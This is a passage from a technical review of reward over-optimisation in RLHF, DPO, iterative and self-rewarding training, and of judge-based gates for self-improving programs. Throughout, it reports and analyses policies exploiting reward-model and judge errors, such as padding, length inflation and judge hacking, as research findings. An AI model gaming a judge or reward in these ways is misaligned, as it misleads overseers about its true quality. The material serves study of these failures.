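Ordinary noise can explain the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter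 policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using at most 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the gold model is a learned judge, so the curves don't measure any difference between its preferences and what people want.

### The same pattern without a reward model

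DPO can over-optimise too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions, and tried seven penalty strengths for each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

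Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in $d$ both fitted the win rates well, and neither was clearly better. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

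Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which does not determine how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two verdicts, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimises the DPO loss. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and puts 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability onto answers outside the data.

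### Do the curves hold for newer models and judges?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the theory. They model each answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

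$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Moving beyond a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$ cannot raise this limit, so the useful distance grows very slowly with data. If the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

The test of this theory used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results are therefore stronger evidence of slow growth than of the square root specifically. The theory predicts that gains level off rather than fall, because it assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. A trained reward model can do worse if it is overconfident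 about unfamiliar answers. The theory also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so it does not cover rounds that collect new verdicts on the policy's latest answers.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that a best-of-$n$ curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose quality is normal, cut off at five standard deviations, and one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 10 undeserved points to its score. The winner's average quality is 2.3 with 100 samples, falls to 1.4 with 1,000 and rises to 2.5 with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. Quality recovers because about a hundred of the 100,000 answers contain the phrase, and the winner is usually the best of them. The theorem's conclusion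 does hold if average quality, plotted against the score, turns at most once.

Recent best-of-$n$ experiments differ on whether accuracy falls at practical sample sizes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that it rises and then falls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to choose among generated images, found that accuracy across all 398 prompts was still rising at 32 samples. On hard prompts, it rose until about 120 samples and then levelled off. In one category, it peaked at 20 samples and was 0.6 points lower at 32. These results are compatible with the standard curve, because the curve in the worked example doesn't peak until about 1,400 samples.

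In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the closest test for language-model judges of open-ended work. They trained policies to write stories using online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy throughout training. They trained smaller judges on story pairs labelled by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had been trained on Reddit votes. Some of these smaller judges gave a verdict directly, and others reasoned first.

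When the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses, and then fell to 501. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak under reasoning judges and 60 under direct ones, even though the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often on a fixed test set. In another comparison, a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set was a poor guide to later performance, as it was for the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared.

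Part of the reason may be that a judge can agree well with true quality overall and still choose poorly among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt, with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the selected answer has an average quality of 0.74, even if the judge is excellent at telling easy prompts from hard ones.

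Raychev and colleagues' results also differ from Gao and colleagues' on policy size. Under a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while smaller policies peaked near the end of training. This comparison measures optimisation in training steps rather than KL divergence, so it does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues' finding.

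A rising gold rating may also include some drift toward preferences that the gold judge shares. In one of the direct-judge runs, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. A different judge preferred the direct-judge policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

True quality does not always rise at first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on mathematics against fixed judges. The judges accepted more of the models' answers, but accuracy stayed flat or fell.

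### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty is the most widely used safeguard against over-optimisation as of 2026. However, the penalty contains no information about which moves away from the reference model improve true quality.

In the exact solution given earlier, the penalty strength $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy responds to the reward, but the reward alone determines which answers become more likely relative to others. Suppose a policy is initially equally likely to write each of three answers from the substance-and-polish example: (3,2), (0,6) and (6,0).

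| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of (0,6) | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 34% | 2.76 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 41% | 2.97 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 91% | 4.54 | −1.04 |

A stricter penalty reduces the damage, but no value of $\beta$ makes the policy better than it was before training. A penalty can help more when the judge is right about small changes and wrong about large ones, because it can stop the policy near the peak in true quality. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

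Stopping too early also limits quality. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 points compared with 357 for the strongest in the runs with KL data. Those policies probably had not reached their peak gold rating. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty altogether, including one that used rule-based rewards. The paper describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not repair the proxy.

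KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of where a reward can be trusted. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that policies with a KL penalty began to over-optimise at KL distances from the reference model where another method was still improving. That method restricts the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on, but allows them to be far from the reference model in KL terms. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the weakness in the earlier example about compliments, where a policy can, with little increase in KL divergence, collapse onto shortcuts that the reference model already uses. A very strong penalty prevents this but also suppresses useful changes.

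Heavy-tailed errors would make the KL penalty ineffective. In the earlier example with error probability $1/x^2$, errors above 1,000 have a one-in-a-million chance. Raising that chance to 1% increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats but adds about 20 points to the average score. Errors above a million are rarer still, but raising their chance to 0.01% adds about 200 points for an increase of under 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and practically no gain in true quality. When they searched a reward model for high-scoring text, they did not find this weakness. If the policy had produced their highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 nats and the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03.

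Changing the reward itself can correct the direction of optimisation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give cautious scores to answers it might otherwise overrate. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the cautious model did better without one.

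## Do repeated rounds add to the error or correct it?

Later rounds can enlarge a reward error, because each one starts from a policy that earlier errors have shifted. They can also correct it, because each round can add verdicts on kinds of answers that nobody had judged before. Which effect is larger depends mainly on the source of the new verdicts.

### When the reference model moves

Iterative DPO normally resets the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty limits only how far the model moves in the current round. Suppose a model pads 10% of its answers and the judge overrates padding by a constant amount. If every round fully optimises the same reward at the same penalty, each round multiplies the odds of a padded answer by the same factor, which is three in the table.

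| Round | Padded answers | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 25% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.07 | 1.76 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.15 nats, so a limit of 0.15 nats per round would never constrain it. Yet the policy ends 1.76 nats from the original model, four times the sum of the individual steps. If every round had used the original model as its reference, the same reward and penalty would have held padding at 25% for any number of rounds.

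If the judge's scores for the original model's answers follow a normal distribution, $K$ complete rounds that each move the model $\varepsilon$ nats leave it $K^2\varepsilon$ nats from the original. Ten rounds of 1 nat each therefore lead to a distance of 100 nats.

Designers have a practical reason to update the reference model anyway. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) explains that DPO with a fixed reference can stall late in training, when the reference model would almost never write the winning answers. The gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss becomes so large that the loss is nearly flat. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 50, training pushes the two probabilities apart only about a seventy-fifth as strongly as at the start. A new reference resets the gap to zero.

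*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, in iterative DPO with a moving reference, every update that changes the policy brings it closer to the best policy according to the source of the verdicts. Repeated rounds therefore improve the policy if that source is faithful to true quality, but move it steadily toward padding if the source overrates padding.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out what happens between a fixed reference and a fully moving one. They study IPO, the relative of DPO that works with an answer's chance of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley-Terry score. Their reference model is a blend, in which $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest policy and $1-\alpha$ the weight on a fixed model. With the original model $\pi_0$ as the fixed one, each round's update is

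$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha \log \pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_0(y) + w_t(y)/\beta + \text{constant},$$

where $w_t(y)$ is the average chance that answer $y$ beats a sampled alternative. If these win rates stayed the same, the pushes from all rounds would add up to $w/(\beta(1-\alpha))$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the total would level off at ten times the push of a single round. With $\alpha = 1$, the standard rule, it has no ceiling. Chen and colleagues prove that if the preferences form a sufficiently consistent ranking, a policy with $\alpha = 1$ eventually gives all its probability to the top-ranked answer. A smaller $\alpha$ prevents complete collapse, but the policy still becomes more concentrated as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The ranking is the judge's, so in the substance-and-polish example the policy would end up giving only the all-polish answer.

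A judge may also have no consistent ranking. It might prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for detail and C to A for tone. With preferences like these and $\alpha = 1$, the policy can circle among the three answers without settling. Chen and colleagues looked for both concentration and oscillation in preferences they built from human ratings of four answers per prompt. The data contained 4,924 consistent rankings and 118 cycles. Greater reliance on the latest policy led to near-total concentration when the rankings were consistent and stronger oscillation when the preferences formed a cycle. However, they applied the update formula directly to the four answers and did not train a language model.

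*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used iterative DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on personas, such as a misanthropic one. The traits grew stronger over the cycles when each cycle continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. In both versions, the DPO reference model was the one the cycle started from, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a changing reference from the effect of inherited weights.

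Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled new answers from the current policy, and the researchers randomly reversed some of the labels. The table gives the policy's win rate against the model it started from, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Verdicts reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
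| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean verdicts, the policy was still improving in the third round, even though its reference moved each time. The result in the bottom row is expected, because most of its verdicts were backwards. In the 10% row, nine verdicts in ten were still right, so the average signal pointed toward better answers, yet quality fell after round two. Overfitting to the mislabeled pairs is a likely cause. The moving reference seems to have contributed, because the third-round win rate was 63.7% when Fu and Xue used a simple average of past policies as the reference. Random reversals partly cancel out, whereas a judge with a consistent bias pushes the policy in the same direction every round.

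### How verdicts shape the next round's data

A biased judge also limits which comparisons are possible in later rounds. In the padding example, a group of four samples at first almost always includes a plain answer. After four rounds, 66% of groups contain only padded answers, which leaves the judge no plain one to choose.

Moving the reference each round makes a mistake slow to undo. Suppose the designers switch after round four to a judge that penalises padding as strongly as the old one rewarded it. If the reference keeps moving, the policy needs four more rounds to return to 10% padding. If training restarts from the original model with the new judge, one round reduces padding to under 4%.

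Judges often favour answers from their own model family, which could especially bias a loop in which a model judges its own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, compares each judge's preference for a related model's answers with the preferences of human labellers and six control judges. In most pairings, the judge was biased toward the related model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found a similar bias in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which gave their own answers higher win rates than the gold judgements did.

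Within a single round, however, the candidates usually all come from the same policy. If the judge adds the same bonus to each, the bonus cancels out, because preference training depends only on differences between scores. The bias matters when some candidates get a larger bonus than others. *Beyond the Surface* identifies writing style as one influence on self-preference, so a judge may favour candidates that sound most like itself. Training would then make the policy's style more uniform from round to round.

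### What fresh verdicts can repair

In the substance-and-polish example, one correct verdict on the all-polish answer was enough to repair the reward. A policy that exploits an error can therefore produce the data needed to fix it.

Wolf and colleagues tested this process over four rounds. They first fine-tuned a policy with 410 million parameters on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. They then trained the policy against the small model for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

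The KL penalty was only 0.0001, which left plenty of room for over-optimisation. Every 300 steps, the researchers used both reward models to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

Each round involved three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts used to train the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling worked best, especially at 50 to 200 nats from the original policy |
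| Reward used to train the policy | The latest reward model; the average score of all of them; their lowest score; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; with 160 million, the average and the lowest score came close to pooling by round four |
| Policy at the start of the round | The original; the previous round's; a blend of earlier starting weights and the latest policy | The original was the most reliable |

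In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. By round four, policies that restarted from the original kept a positive gold score even at large distances. The gap between the small model's score and the gold score narrowed in each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

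By round four, pooling gave the reward model four times as many verdicts as it had in round one, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of data. The setting that used only the latest verdicts controls for this, because its reward model always learned from one round's verdicts. It still did much better in round four than in round one. New verdicts therefore helped partly because they covered the answers that an optimised policy writes. This setting had only four seeds, so the evidence is a little weaker.

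When each round started from the previous round's policy, the new policy inherited over-optimised weights and over-optimised again in round two. Its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted from the original improved each round using the same kind of sampled data, so the data alone can't have caused the failure. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to heavy training, which left the policy with too little variety in its answers to find better ones. Blended starting points led to steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover. Restarting has a drawback too, since it discards any useful progress the previous policy had made.

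It is unclear whether more rounds would remove the remaining error. A reward model would be stable if optimising a policy against it and retraining on the results produced the same model. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a stable model under certain conditions, but Wolf and colleagues note that their setting does not meet these conditions, because a small change in the reward can produce a large change in the policy.

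### Errors that fresh verdicts leave in place

The improvement in this experiment depended on the labeller. The gold model supplied new verdicts in every round and also measured true quality, so its verdicts were right by definition. A policy that judges itself has no source of verdicts known to be right, and its new verdicts can repeat the old mistakes. The results of Wolf and colleagues are therefore good evidence for collecting trustworthy verdicts repeatedly, but they give only weak support to repeated self-judgement.

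Even trustworthy verdicts correct overrating more easily than underrating. The policy produces more of the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates, so the labeller soon sees them, but it produces fewer of the kinds that the reward model underrates, so the labeller may never see those. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary sampling, which may never find the best answer if the policy gives it a small probability. For example, suppose one answer in 10,000 is unusually frank and better than the rest. A round with 2,000 answers, as in the Wolf experiment, has only an 18% chance of including at least one such answer.

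The reward model must also be able to learn the correction. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward model always trained on the true score. Each "answer" was a point in ten-dimensional space, and true quality had one sharp peak. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model learned from the 50 most recent points, five of them new. The policy first moved toward the peak, then drifted away as it exploited errors in the reward model.

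Repeated rounds can add to the error because the policy also influences what the reward model learns next. A small reward model can't fit the true score everywhere, so it fits the region that supplies its data and becomes less accurate elsewhere. Ordinary training maximizes the current model's reward without accounting for this effect. Gauthier and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and found that collapse was most likely when it was too small to represent true quality. Larger models could do substantially better with no other change. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from their larger reward models.

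### Every update passes, and true quality falls

Decline over many rounds can happen without a noisy judge or a policy that searches for loopholes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this with a simple construction in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They treat an AI agent as a computer program and the judge as a gate, meaning an automatic procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version.

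Their first theorem, which concerns a single update, shows that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if programs can run for any length of time. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and success means outputting 1. A proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting the replacement therefore approves a program no better than the old one, while rejecting it misses an improvement. The same limit applies to a gate that makes random choices if its chance of error must be at most one in three. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

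A time limit removes this difficulty. Suppose the gate tests each candidate on a finite list for at most $T$ steps. A candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would not finish in time. If the list contains a candidate that scores higher within the time limit, the gate can reliably find it, but Proposition 2 in the paper shows that true quality can still fall.

Let the *timed score* be the number of tasks a program solves within $T$ steps, and the *true score* the number it eventually solves. The smallest example has two tasks. The old program solves both but takes more than $T$ steps on each, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 2. The new program solves the first task at once and never solves the second, so both its scores are 1. The gate accepts the update because the timed score rose, even though the true score fell.

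With four tasks, the same trade can happen twice:

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | fast | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | fast | fast | fails | fails | 2 | 2 |

In general, with $2k$ tasks, the program after $i$ updates has a timed score of $i$ and a true score of $2k - i$. After $k$ updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to $k$ and the true score has fallen from $2k$ to $k$. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another that the program could solve slowly. The gate cannot detect the loss because it stops each run before a slow task can finish. Similarly, a judge that reads only the first page of a long report would miss a loss if the policy improved that page while the rest got worse.

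By the last round, the gap between the two scores has shrunk from $2k$ to zero, so the timed score is perfectly accurate, but the program has lost half its ability. A narrowing gap between reward and true quality therefore does not by itself show improvement. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the narrowing was a good sign because the gold score also rose.

The proposition shows that such a chain of updates can exist, but not how often real training makes losing trades. Moser and colleagues chose the programs by hand, and the same gate would also accept one that solved every task quickly. In this example, testing the programs with a long enough time limit would reveal the loss. It remains unknown how fast the true score could fall if the source of the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

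### Can self-rewarding training correct itself?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model with no outside feedback. In their theory, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy gives it:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

Each round samples $n$ pairs of answers and trains a new policy with a DPO-like loss, using the current policy as the reference. Putting this reward into the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives

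$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Likely answers become more likely, and their order never changes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. The first wrong answer's share rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. If the most likely answer had been the right one, the same process would have made the model more accurate.

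The main theorem bounds $F_T$, the share of prompts on which, after $T$ rounds, the policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

- $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its most likely answer, over all prompts and all rounds.
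- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up.
- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the original model is. It is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer.
- The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that both $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that the model class contains the exact solution, and that the KL penalty is weak, with $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Fu and colleagues also derive a version for a simple linear model, but not for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

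The theorem treats $B_T$ as the part that depends on the original model. $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues take as the reason iteration succeeds where a single round fails. But $c$ is defined to include the original model's lowest confidence, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. $B_T$ is therefore no larger than $A$ even when $T = 1$, and for a given $c$, extra rounds can reduce the bound by at most half.

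A more basic limitation is that the theorem does not include true quality. It defines "success" as the model being confident in its own favourite answer, so the policy that became 98% sure of a wrong answer would count as a success. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

Log-probability is also a poor model of a judge. In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, the policy scores answers using a separate prompt that contains a scoring guide, so it can rate an answer it seldom writes above one it writes often. A log-probability reward always ranks the more probable answer higher. It also tends to favour short answers, because each extra token (a word or part of a word) lowers an answer's total probability, whereas judges often favour long ones. The theory removes this length effect by assuming that all answers have the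 same length.

The two kinds of reward are more alike on questions with a definite answer. If a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, its most likely answer is a sensible guess. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

On open-ended tasks, a model spreads its probability over a vast number of acceptable answers. If even the most likely version of a 200-token letter has an average probability of 80% per token, its total probability is about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and $c$ can be no larger than this. The theorem would then require on the order of $10^{19}$ samples per round just to guarantee that the model becomes confident in one version of the letter.

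## What has happened to quality in repeated rounds of open-ended training?

In most published runs, quality improves for one to three rounds. Few experiments go further, and several record a decline by round three. A judge's preferences explain some of these declines, but others occurred in runs without a judge.

### Early results

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on its own judgments. They first fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on model-written judgments that agreed with human rankings to produce M1. Two rounds of DPO, each with new prompts, then produced M2 and M3.

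| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when acting as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

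The win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. The researchers also compared answers blind on 50 prompts, preferring M1 to a baseline model in 14 cases, M2 in 28 and M3 in 33. The first DPO round very likely improved the answers, but the evidence for the second is weaker, because five extra wins out of 50 could be chance. The lower scores on factual recall and science look more like forgetting than reward drift, since the training prompts had little to do with those tests.

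Length can grow much faster than it did here. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for three rounds against a fixed reward model. With ordinary iterative DPO, the average answer reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers, and some of the text was meaningless repetition. The paper's results table lists a win rate after round three of 57.6%, or 45.5% after correcting for length. Its text gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, but that is probably the difference between those two figures.

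From round two onward, a second version of the run added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y^{+}) - h(x,y^{-})\big] + \alpha\big(|y^{+}| - |y^{-}|\big)\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and the other terms are the same as in the ordinary DPO loss. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a pair whose winner is 50 tokens shorter than the loser starts the round with about 2.7 times the gradient weight of a pair whose winner is 50 tokens longer. Answers stayed near 2,000 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on longer answers.

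Other tests were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, a policy trained only on the first round's data scored 22.1. After three rounds, the score was 20.7 with the length term and 18.1 without it. Even with the length term, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three. The rising win rate may also reflect preferences shared by the judge and the reward model, because GPT-4 judged the answers and had also produced the rankings used to train the reward model.

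A model judge's scores can diverge from human scores even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 was both author and judge of 23 college application essays. As judge, it scored a draft and suggested improvements, and as author, it revised the draft. This cycle ran five times. Three human annotators scored each draft using the same guide. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, but the human scores fell at the last edit. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its own drafts, but the human scores for them were rising by the end.

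The gap between the judge's scores and human scores seems to have depended more on the conversation history than on the model's preferences. A second GPT-3.5 judge saw one draft at a time, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap was also statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports gains through all three rounds of training. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes open-ended tasks based on Wikipedia articles. Another copy, the Solver, searches for information and answers them. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the article, lists requirements for a good answer and checks the Solver's answer against them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver meets about half the requirements, so the tasks become harder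 as the Solver improves. The KL penalty always measures divergence from the original model, which avoids the problem of a moving reference.

The table gives the average score on eight open-ended benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the scorer.

| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |
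| Qwen3-8B, Challenger frozen after round 1 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no checks on the Challenger's tasks | 37.7 | similar to full method | similar to full method | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no length penalty | 37.7 | similar to full method | similar to full method | 32.8 |

The gains mostly shrank from round to round. Part of the first gain came from learning the format for searching, which a model only has to learn once. The Solvers also improved on short factual questions, which were not in the training tasks. Qwen3-8B's average on these questions rose from 54.0% to 61.8%, so the gains were not only in style. But on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, all three models peaked before round three and then lost 0.5 to 0.8 points.

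DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), shows a much sharper reversal. It starts from a DPO-trained policy and uses the policy's own probabilities as the judge. An answer's score is $\beta \log(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_{t-2})$, which is high if the previous round of training made that answer more likely. Each round samples 16 answers per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Without a correction, the winners in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. DICE subtracts a penalty per character, chosen to bring the average length difference close to zero, and mixes in some of the original preference data.

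The researchers compared DICE with a policy that judges its own answers through a written scoring guide. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions:

| Policy and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, scoring guide | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
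| Zephyr-7B, scoring guide | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |

With DICE, both policies lost most of their earlier gains in round three, and their win rates without length correction also fell. The DICE paper mentions that earlier self-rewarding work also improved for only three rounds. However, Yuan and colleagues stopped at M3, so their results do not show what another round would have done.

### Training on user dissatisfaction

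*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that uses about 10,500 conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied with a chatbot's reply. GPT-4 had inferred the dissatisfaction from what the user wrote next. The method pairs each disliked reply with a new answer from the current policy and labels the new answer the winner, without checking that it is better.

The study compared DRIFT with two other iterative methods. SPIN treats a reply that satisfied the user, or another reference answer, as the winner and the policy's own answer as the loser. On user data, iterative DPO takes both answers from the policy, but gives it the user's complaint before it writes the winner. Neither method uses a judge on the user data. A second set of experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. In those experiments, a reward model chose the winners for iterative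 DPO.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy | WildBench score before training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, user data | 48.7 | 42.9 | 37.9 |
| Iterative DPO, user data | 48.7 | 46.3 | 46.2 |
| DRIFT, user data | 48.7 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| SPIN, UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 48.8 | 48.5 |
| DRIFT, UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 50.9 | 50.3 |

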